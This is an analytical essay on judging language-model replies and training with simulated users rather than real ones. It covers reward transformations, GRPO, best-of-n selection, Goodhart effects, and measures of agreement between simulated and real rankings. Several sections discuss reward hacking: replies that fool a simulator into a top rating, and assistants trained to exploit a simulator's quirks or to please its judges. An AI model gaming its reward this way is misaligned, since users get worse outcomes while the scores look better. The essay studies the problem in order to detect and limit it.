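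Another weakness of a plain sum is that a high score on one outcome can hide a dangerously low score on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) addresses this by transforming the rewards around a minimum desirable score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) measures each score from a reference point and applies a log-sigmoid function, $\log\left(1/(1+e^{-z})\right)$, which flattens for high scores and keeps falling for low ones. The sum of the transformed scores then favours replies that are good in every respect.

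Such rules make the level matter again, because the curve bends at a particular place. Suppose that A scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while B scores 1 and 0. A has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1, but B has the higher transformed sum, −1.01 to −1.36. If a simulator's bias added three points to both harmlessness scores and the reference point stayed where it was, A would have the higher transformed sum, −0.18 to −0.36, so a bias shared by both responses would change the choice.

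### When a reply may harm a few users

The same message can come from users in very different situations. In a hypothetical example, every user would rate response A 7 out of 10. Response B would get 7.3 from 98% of users and seriously harm the other 2%, who would rate it 2. B has the higher average, about 7.2, so a simulator that ranks B first has ranked the averages correctly.

A designer who finds this unacceptable could reject any reply that seriously harms more than 1% of users. The simulator then has to get the rate of harm approximately right. If it estimates that B harms 0.2% of users, it still ranks A as the safer reply, but B passes the test and is chosen for its higher average score. Detecting the harm at all takes many rollouts. Even if the simulated users are as varied as the real ones, three rollouts will miss a harm that affects 2% of users 94% of the time, and 50 rollouts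 will miss it 36% of the time.

Simulators may also be less accurate for the groups that a designer most needs to check. *Lost in Simulation* compared real and simulated users for speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistants succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often with AAVE speakers, and the simulated users' calibration error was 8.6 points higher for that group. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success reached 19 points. These success rates are for whole assistants rather than individual responses, but they suggest that a simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it would detect harm to a particular group.

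### Where to spend costly help

If human advisers can take only a few conversations, the system has to choose which conversations to give them, as well as which replies to send. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues studied a similar decision in medicine in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). Doctors and an algorithm examined photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%, but dividing the images optimally between them would have reduced the overall rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more errors than average on a small set, so the doctors' time was best spent on that set.

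Raghu and colleagues rank the cases by the difference between the doctors' expected error and the algorithm's. The corresponding score for a conversation is how much an adviser would improve on the assistant's best reply.

In a constructed example, an adviser can take only one of two conversations. The adviser would raise the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50 in the first and from 0.60 to 0.65 in the second. The simulator correctly predicts that the adviser would help in both, but it underestimates the first gain at 0.05 and overestimates the second at 0.10. The adviser therefore takes the second conversation, and the gain is 0.05 instead of 0.20. If the simulator had overestimated the chance of success in each conversation by the same amount with and without the adviser, the estimated gains would have been correct and the adviser would have taken the first.

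### How much distortion each rule tolerates

A simulator's errors also matter when its scores train the assistant. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation* (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, generates several replies to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse the quantity that determines how strongly it encourages or discourages reply $i$:

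$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the reply, such as its simulated outcome, and $G$ is the number of replies.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback instead maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the reply probabilities have changed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best possible result for a prompt $x$:

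$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares these two methods with the other decision rules. In each row, $\alpha$ is a positive number and $c$ is any constant.

| Decision rule | Distortion it tolerates | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reply with the highest average | Any strictly increasing change to the averages | If $f$ is increasing, the reply with the largest $V$ also has the largest $f(V)$ |
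| Train with GRPO | A positive rescaling and a shift, which may differ between prompts | $\alpha r + c$ multiplies both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by $\alpha$, which cancels |
| Train to the KL-regularised optimum | Only a shift, which may differ between prompts | $e^{(r+c)/\beta} = e^{c/\beta}e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant factor |
| Send the reply with the highest weighted sum of outcomes | A shift in each outcome, and one positive rescaling of all outcomes together | $\sum_k w_k(\alpha r_k + c_k) = \alpha\sum_k w_k r_k + \text{constant}$ |
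| Give help to the conversations that gain most | A shift within each conversation, and any increasing change to the gains that is the same everywhere | Subtraction removes the shift, and the change preserves the order of the gains |
| Send a reply only if it passes a fixed bar | Errors that leave the estimate on the correct side, so accuracy is needed near the bar | An error smaller than the distance to the bar cannot carry the estimate across it |

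GRPO can train a model differently on two sets of rewards that rank the replies in the same order. In a constructed group of three replies with rewards of 2, 6 and 7, $A_i$ is −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93, so training encourages the middle reply. If a simulator instead gives rewards of 2, 3 and 7, $A_i$ is −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and training discourages the middle reply. Groups of two are an exception, because Vojnovic and Yun show that $A_i$ is then +1 for the better reply and −1 for the worse one, regardless of the gap between their rewards.

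GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards because it divides by their standard deviation, which discards information about how much the replies differ. Two prompts can therefore get equally strong updates even if the choice of reply barely matters for one and matters greatly for the other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a difficulty bias to this division and proposes a version without it. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that GRPO weights an improvement on a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Without the division, every prompt has the same weight, but a simulator that exaggerates the differences between replies on some prompts will give those prompts too much influence.

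The KL-regularised optimum depends on the size of every gap. If A and B were equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their new probabilities is $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$. If these are the only two replies, A is one point better and $\beta$ is 0.5, then A's probability is 88%. It rises to 98% if the simulator doubles the gap and falls to 73% if the simulator halves it. Each ratio corresponds to exactly one gap, so any distortion other than adding the same constant to every score changes the result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same property for the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities in this way.

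If a simulator shrinks all gaps by the same factor, the designer can compensate by changing $\beta$, but not if the factor varies between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) avoids this problem by replacing each reward with the reply's rank among those the original model would give. Any distortion that preserves the order of the rewards then leaves the training signal unchanged. But the method also discards the size of the real gaps, so a reply that is slightly better than the others gets the same top rank as one that is far better.

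### Adding "refer" to the candidates

Defenders of ranking have a good reply to the argument about fixed bars. A bar of 70% probably represents what some alternative would achieve, such as a human adviser's success rate. The designer can add "refer the user to an adviser" and "do nothing" to the candidates, simulate what happens after each one, and choose the one that ranks highest. *Proactive Service Agents* traces this approach to a classic analysis that compared inaction, dialogue and automatic action by their expected utility.

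Rho and Lee's reward model has the same structure. It fixes the value of rejecting every reply at zero and scores each reply relative to that option. A positive score means the reply is better than rejecting them all, and any error common to all the options, including rejection, cancels. The standard for accepting a reply can also differ between prompts, since people may accept small flaws in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer.

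The comparison works only if the simulator is as accurate about referral as it is about the assistant's replies. Suppose A actually solves the problem for 50% of users and referral does so for 60%. Simulated users follow every instruction in A perfectly, which adds 30 points to its estimated success rate, but the simulator overestimates referral by only 5 points. The estimates are then 80% for A and 65% for referral, so the assistant sends A even though referral helps more users. The bias shared by the replies becomes response-specific when referral is an option. Referral is also difficult to simulate because its outcome depends on events outside the chat, such as whether the user makes the call and how long they have to wait.

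A medical experiment gives some reason to doubt that simulators are equally reliable here. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations and chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. People who consulted a language model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 57.3% for simulated patients who consulted the same models. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either right in all ten trials or wrong in all ten, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do in the same scenario.

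Bean and colleagues also found that people did not consistently follow the models' suggestions. The study used models from 2024 and participants who imagined their symptoms, so its results can't establish how often ill people today act on a referral. It also didn't compare a referral with another reply at the same point in the conversation. But a simulator that wrongly predicts which level of care people will choose is a weak basis for deciding when to refer them.

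Some thresholds are fixed limits, not comparisons with another option. If a regulator or a company decides that no reply may seriously harm more than 1% of users, the system has to compare each reply's estimated rate of serious harm with that limit. Adding "do nothing" as an option would give the assistant something safe to send, but the system would still need to know whether the other replies exceed the limit.

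### Accurate differences

Many of these decisions require something between a correct order and correct levels. They need the simulated differences to be about the right size:

$$\hat V(a) - \hat V(b) \approx V(a) - V(b)$$

A simulator can meet this standard while overestimating every outcome in a conversation by three points, because the gaps between replies stay the same. It fails if it exaggerates those gaps, even if it ranks the replies correctly. As Blana words it, absolute validity is the same standard for driving simulators.

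How accurate the differences must be depends on what the system weighs them against. In the example with two outcomes, B's real lead in satisfaction was 2 points and A's lead in wellbeing was 3. The simulator could have overstated B's lead by up to 1 point without changing the choice, but the actual overstatement was 2 points. For a clarifying question, the margin for error is the gap between the expected gain and the burden of asking. For an adviser with time for one conversation, it is the gap between the largest gain and the second largest.

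A designer may not know these margins when running the simulation. Fernández-Loría and Loría acknowledge that accurate estimates may matter for their own sake when it is unclear how people will use them. A team might collect scores to choose between replies, then later use them to set a limit on harm or decide how many advisers to hire. An error that cancelled out when the team compared replies could change those later decisions.

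## The case for testing the chosen response on real people

The first two positions judge a simulator by its errors on a given set of candidate replies. According to the third, that check is incomplete because the system chooses the reply a user receives for its high simulated score, which makes that reply an atypical candidate. The score can be high because the reply is good or because the simulator overrates it. A simulator that ranked a thousand ordinary replies well may therefore do worse on the few it puts first. Testing this requires observing the outcomes of those few replies for real users.

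### How much of the predicted gain is real

Suppose an assistant could give many different replies at one point in a conversation, and the simulated and real outcomes of those replies are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If the real outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$, then a reply whose simulated outcome is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected real outcome $\rho\sigma z$ above average.

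*Best-of-n* selection generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. The expected real gain over a randomly picked candidate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

For 4 candidates, $m_n$ is about 1.03, and for 16 it is about 1.77. At a correlation of 0.4, the gain is 0.41 standard deviations with 4 candidates and 0.71 with 16. A simulator this weak orders only 63% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, but choosing with it still improves the average outcome, and adding candidates always increases the gain. Regret also grows, from 0.62 to 1.06 standard deviations, because the extra candidates would increase a perfect simulator's gain even more.

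The simulator's forecast of the gain can be far too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for a score that equals the real outcome plus independent normal noise. The expected share of a candidate's score advantage that is real is the variance of the real outcomes divided by the variance of the scores. This equals $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores and real outcomes. At a correlation of 0.4, the share is 16%. With 16 candidates, the simulator would predict a gain of 4.4 standard deviations of the real outcome, and users would get 0.71.

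Agreement is also lower among the candidates with the highest simulated scores. In the same normal model, a correlation of 0.4 across all candidates falls to about 0.18 among the top tenth. A check on randomly sampled replies would not show this drop.

Recent evidence suggests that the normal model is a fair description of reward models, at least over the range that researchers have tested. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a much larger one, which stood in for people. They found that selection behaves much like choosing among normal draws on the basis of noisy preferences. They also proved an upper limit on the real gain:

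$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how hard the system selects. $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, harder selection cannot raise the limit, and more data raises it slowly. If every response is relevant, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the data limit by about 40%. By analogy, the amount of real user data a simulator is based on would limit how many candidates are worth generating.

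### Rare errors that selection finds

When the simulator's errors are normally distributed, the chosen response does less well than predicted, but selection never makes the average outcome worse. Rare, very large errors can make it worse. In a constructed example, one candidate in 100 contains a phrase that makes the simulated user declare the problem solved and give the top rating. Real users find these replies two standard deviations worse than average. The other candidates follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.4. The table shows gains over an average ordinary reply, in standard deviations.

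| Constructed example: number of candidates | Gain with normal errors only | Gain when 1% of candidates fool the simulator | Chance that the chosen reply is one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.94 | −0.46 | 47% |

The gain peaks at around 8 candidates and turns into a loss by 64. A test on randomly drawn pairs would barely reveal the problem, because the share of pairs ranked correctly falls only from 63% to 62%. Two simulators with almost the same measured agreement can therefore lead to very different outcomes when a system uses their scores to choose responses, which is the strongest argument for the third position.

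Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the limiting cases. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They write the score as the real value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and accept only candidates that score above a threshold. Suppose the error has a heavy tail (extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution), and that tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of $V$. Raising the threshold then eventually brings the average real value of accepted candidates back to the average for all candidates, because almost every very high score comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is thin enough and real value has no upper limit, the average real value of accepted candidates keeps growing as the threshold rises.

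In the constructed example, the outcome falls below the starting point because the replies the simulator overrates are worse than average. If they were of average quality, the gain would shrink towards zero, as in Kwa and colleagues' result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law, which is particularly heavy-tailed, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Independence between the goal and the error is a strong assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it. It finds that when both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect.

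It is uncertain whether user simulators make such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and concluded that the models' scores were consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They measured scores, not errors, and neither model was a user simulator. A rating from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense because it has a maximum, but the replies in the constructed example need only a top rating to win.

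Gao and colleagues observed the rise and fall directly. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. As the researchers selected harder on a smaller model's score, the larger model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

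where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it successfully up to 60,000.

Normally distributed noise alone would have produced a steady rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the smaller model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the model might score longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. Their experiment included no human judgments, however, and they warn that reward models may be more similar to one another than to people.

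### An experiment that varied only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test the result of selection on people. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. The starting model, the scoring rules and the language models that judged the conversations stayed the same, and only the simulated user differed. The four simulators were all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

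- **Basic role-play:** a prompt adapted from CollabLLM told the model to act as a user from the first message onwards.
- **Real openings:** the first message came from a real user, and the role-playing model wrote the rest.
- **Personas:** as with real openings, but the prompt could also make the user impatient, careless about spelling or prone to side questions.
- **Fine-tuned:** the researchers trained the model on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

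Training with the basic role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant had at least five turns with two assistants that answered side by side. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it.

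The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people showed no detectable preference for it despite its 20-point gain with the simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with basic role-play, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 50%.

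The study has limits as evidence for the third position. Participants judged each reply as they read it, so the win rates don't measure what the replies led to later. Only the simplest of the three role-play methods was tested on people. Each simulator was trained only once per starting model, and the confidence intervals don't cover any variation between training runs.

### The benchmark results and the size of the simulator

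Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. In each task, the assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply. Language models other than the judges used in training then check the reply against a list of about eleven requirements. The table shows how often the assistant in each row beat the one in each column, with ties counted as half a win. The margins of error are just under 3 points.

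| Assistant trained with | Beat untrained | Beat basic role-play | Beat real openings | Beat personas | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | | | | | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | | | | 53.6% |
| Real openings | 59.9% | 55.2% | | | 56.6% |
| Personas | 61.3% | 56.6% | 51.0% | | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 61.5% |

More realistic role-play helped, but no version matched the fine-tuned simulator. The difference between the fine-tuned and basic simulators was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of requirements met, and was not significant for mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing, so the choice of simulator may matter less for other tasks than it did there.

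A larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant. The share of requirements the assistant met rose from 60.7% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator to 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion, though the first increase was within the margin of error. When the simulator role-played personas instead, the assistant met 57.7% of requirements with the original model, 57.5% with a newer 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% with a newer 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

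They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversation histories. On WildBench, it roughly tied with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench suits this method because the test has the same format as the training, and its scores can't reflect the later benefit of asking a question. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher.

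Fine-tuning the simulator gave a smaller advantage in a follow-up, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, which applied the same WildBench procedure to an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. The assistant met 28.8% of requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. An external judge provided the reward in both cases. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant of that size, the corresponding gap, between real openings and fine-tuning, was about 5 points. The follow-up used smaller simulators and scored every turn separately, and it did not test the trained assistants on people.

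### Whether another simulator can replace people

Human tests are slow. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants typically took 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to choose between the two replies. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations, far more than people could supply at that pace. An assistant also can't try out a reply on other people before sending it. In practice, designers who accept the third position can only test a finished assistant or a sample of the replies that the system chose.

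A cheaper check is to test the trained assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. If the assistant has learned to exploit one simulator's quirks, its advantage should shrink with another. Suh and colleagues ran this check with each of their simulators and with a second fine-tuned one, trained on later WildChat conversations that didn't overlap with the first set. The table compares the resulting score gaps, in points out of 100, with people's preferences.

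| Comparison | Win rate with people | Gap with basic role-play simulator | Gap with fine-tuned simulator | Gap with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 20.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned, against untrained | 58.1% | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.7 |

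The basic role-play simulator rated the two trained assistants almost equally, although people preferred one of them. Both fine-tuned simulators showed the difference, as did the other two role-play simulators, which estimated it at 4.6 and 5.0 points. A designer who had also tried any of these four would have had a warning before paying participants. This supports Suh and colleagues' suggestion that testing across simulators can be a practical proxy for testing on people.

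The proxy did not reproduce everything that people reported. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with basic role-play led the untrained one by 11.9 points, but people had no clear preference between them. That lead is bigger than the 9.8-point gap between the two trained assistants, which people could tell apart. Training may have taught the assistants to please the judges, so that they score well with any simulator. If so, changing the simulated user would not correct the error in the scoring.

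Ranking three assistants is also a small test. Even the basic role-play simulator put them in an order consistent with people's preferences, if its 0.2-point gap counts as a difference. And the simulators don't provide independent evidence, since all of them were built from the same model or trained on the same kind of data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models in its review of earlier work, reporting that combining several of them reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it.

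Measuring how human a simulator sounds takes even less effort. Suh and colleagues compared nine such measures with the quality of the assistants each simulator produced. Ranking simulators by similarity of meaning to the real user's next message, by message length or by ending the conversation at the right time gave roughly the same order as ranking their assistants by quality, but ranking them by average word length or capitalisation did not.

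### From training to a choice among a few replies

A defender of simulation can accept Suh and colleagues' result but doubt that it applies to an assistant that chooses among four replies. Their training also compared small groups of conversations, five from each starting point, but it repeated the comparison for about 300 rounds and changed the assistant each time. A habit that pleased the simulator could become more common each round until it appeared in most replies.

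Best-of-n does not carry earlier selections forward in this way. If a kind of reply makes up a fraction $q$ of the candidates, the chance that it appears among $n$ of them is at most $nq$, and the system can't pick it more often than it appears. With four candidates, a flaw found in 1% of replies can reach at most 4% of users, however highly the simulator scores it. Gao and colleagues measure selection pressure by KL divergence, which is about 0.6 when choosing among 4 replies and about 1.8 among 16, compared with 10 at the high end of their experiment.

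The negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. An agent that used rollouts to choose its messages kept about a quarter of its gain with the simulated partner when it negotiated with people. An agent trained against that partner gained almost as much in simulation but kept none of the gain with people. The experiment compared whole agents in a simple game, but the result is close to what the selection argument predicts.

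Training against a role-playing simulator doesn't always fail either. CollabLLM used the kind of prompt that Suh and colleagues adapted for basic role-play, and it still raised satisfaction among real users. Its reference articles and length penalty may have made it harder to score well with the simulator without helping the user. The two studies also measured people's reactions differently, one with ratings from separate groups and the other with side-by-side choices, so comparing them can't show why their results differed.

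Theory also gives best-of-n some support. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, for a given reward model, no other method that samples and scores replies can achieve a much higher win rate. Its results on expected reward are less favourable to best-of-n, and win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A reply that usually pleases users slightly more but occasionally does serious harm can have a high win rate and a poor average outcome.

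The designer also controls the number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, beyond which stronger selection no longer improves the true reward. In the constructed example with replies that fool the simulator, the threshold is around 8 candidates. The simulated score keeps rising past 8, so the designer needs some real outcomes to find the threshold.

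Even with few candidates, selection pressure builds up if the system chooses again at every turn. Over five turns with four candidates each, the system scores 20 replies. If the simulator overrates 1% of replies enough for them to be chosen, at least one will reach the user in about 18% of conversations. If the designer then trains the assistant on the chosen replies, as CollabLLM did, later candidates will include more of these overrated replies, and the limit of $nq$ will rise with each round.

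## How to measure agreement between simulated and real rankings

A designer who has real outcomes for options that the simulator has also scored can compare the two sets of scores in several ways. The results can differ widely for the same simulator because each measure penalises different mistakes. The options may be candidate responses in one conversation or whole assistants. In robotics, where much of the recent work on this question comes from, they are usually policies, the models that control a robot.

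### Seven measures

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order | How often does the simulator order two options correctly? |
| Kendall's tau | Correctly ordered pairs minus wrongly ordered pairs, divided by all pairs | The same, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance |
| Spearman's rho | $1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the difference between option $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of options | How far are the options from their correct places? |
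| Pearson's r | Covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the product of their standard deviations | How close are the scores to a straight-line relationship? |
| Top-1 match | 1 if the simulator's first choice is really the best option, otherwise 0 | Does the simulator pick the best option? |
| Regret | Real outcome of the best option minus that of the simulator's first choice | How much does the simulator's choice cost? |
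| Mean maximum rank violation | For each option, the largest real gap in any wrongly ordered pair that includes it, averaged over options | How large are the differences that the simulator gets backwards? |

Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. None of the seven measures tests absolute validity. A simulator that scores every response 20 points too high still has a Pearson's r of 1, so a designer who needs accurate values has to look at the errors in the simulated scores.

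The last measure comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). Rank correlations penalise a simulator equally for swapping two almost identical policies and for swapping a good one with a bad one. The new measure weights each mistake by the real gap. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) writes the violation for options $i$ and $j$, with real scores $R$ and predicted scores $\hat R$, as

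$$\mathrm{violation}(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two orders differ and 0 otherwise. Robotics studies often report this violation measure with Pearson's r. For example, *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average r of 0.911 and an average violation of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

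### Equal agreement, different regret

In a constructed example, two simulators score the same five candidate responses. One swaps the top two and the other swaps the bottom two.

| Constructed example | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real score | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Simulator 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Simulator 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Five of the seven measures can't tell these simulators apart.

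| Measure | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pearson's r | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 4 | 4 |
| Top-1 match | 0 | 1 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

Each simulator gets one of the ten pairs wrong, so tau is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Two responses are each one place away from their correct rank, so rho is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Both responses in the swapped pair have a worst violation of 10 and the other three have none, so the average worst violation is 4. But an assistant that sends only its first choice loses 10 points with simulator 1 and nothing with simulator 2.

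Top-1 match and regret differ when the best options are close. If B's real score were 69, simulator 1 would still fail to pick the best response, but its regret would be only 1.

Pearson's r can even be higher for the worse simulator. Suppose a third simulator gives the five responses 95, 45, 44, 43 and 42. It ranks them all correctly, so choosing its top response gives zero regret, but its r is only 0.74 because its scores, plotted against the real ones, are far from a straight line.

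The mean maximum rank violation puts an upper limit on regret. If the simulator picks B when A is best, A and B each have a maximum violation at least as large as the regret. With $n$ options and no ties, regret therefore can't exceed $n/2$ times this mean. For the five responses above, the limit is $2.5 \times 4 = 10$, which simulator 1 reaches.

Such disagreements between measures also occur in real data. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three robot simulators with real robots, using the same five policies. When the researchers changed the visual conditions, such as the lighting, the simulator SIMPLER had a rho of 0.70 and a violation of 0.102. Another simulator, REALM, had a lower rho of 0.60 but also a smaller violation of 0.046. SIMPLER ranked the best policy first, while REALM ranked the second-best policy first. So SIMPLER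 was better for choosing a policy, even though its worst mistakes were larger.

### A high correlation with large errors

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the order is nearly right but the values are far off. The paper studies world models, which generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Eight versions of one policy attempted tasks from the same 300 starting positions, first in LIBERO, an established physics simulator, and then inside the world models. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%.

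A baseline world model had a rho of 0.90 and an r of 0.91, but it underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points.

| Success in LIBERO | Underestimate | Success in the baseline world model |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 18.3 points | 66.7% |
| 82.0% | 12.7 points | 69.3% |
| 79.0% | 12.0 points | 67.0% |

The best policy came last of the three. With eight policies, a rho of 0.90 also means that no weaker policy came first, so a designer would have picked the one with 82.0%, for a regret of 3 points. That gap is about the size of the sampling error for 300 independent attempts per policy. The errors matter more if the designer requires a success rate of 70%, because a designer using the baseline would wrongly reject all three.

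Davies and colleagues' own model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. But their reference was another simulator, so these figures don't measure how well either world model predicts results on a real robot. In the Veo study, which used real robots, the simulator also ranked eight policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

A high correlation for one outcome also may not extend to another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in simulation and on a physical robot arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both settings, but at unrelated rates. A user simulator that predicts satisfaction well would therefore need a separate check for harm.

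### Ties and near-ties

Researchers in machine translation have dealt with these problems for longer. They use automatic metrics to score translations and check the metrics against human judgements. The annual conference WMT has run such comparisons since 2007. It used Spearman's rho until 2013, then Pearson's r, then pairwise accuracy from 2021, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). Each change addressed a weakness in the previous measure but sometimes brought back an older weakness.

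Ties can make measures of agreement misleading. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it ranks the four tied translations. A common version of Kendall's tau gives the two metrics almost equal scores, 0.78 and 0.77, and three other versions give the second metric a perfect 1.0.

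Deutsch and colleagues instead count a pair as correct if both sets of scores put it in the same order or both tie it. Under this rule, the first metric scores 0.93 and the second 0.60. Metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce ties, so the researchers add tie calibration, which turns close scores into ties before the comparison.

They also found that tied scores can inflate a metric's average tau. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined for that sentence, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. Rounding a leading metric's scores into a few broad bins greatly raised its average tau by excluding many difficult sentences. A user simulator's average tau would rise in the same way if it gave every reply an 8 in difficult conversations.

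If real users like two replies equally, it doesn't matter which one the simulator prefers, so Deutsch and colleagues' measure is stricter than necessary for choosing a reply. But if the simulator gives the same score to two replies that users rate differently, the assistant has to pick between them at random.

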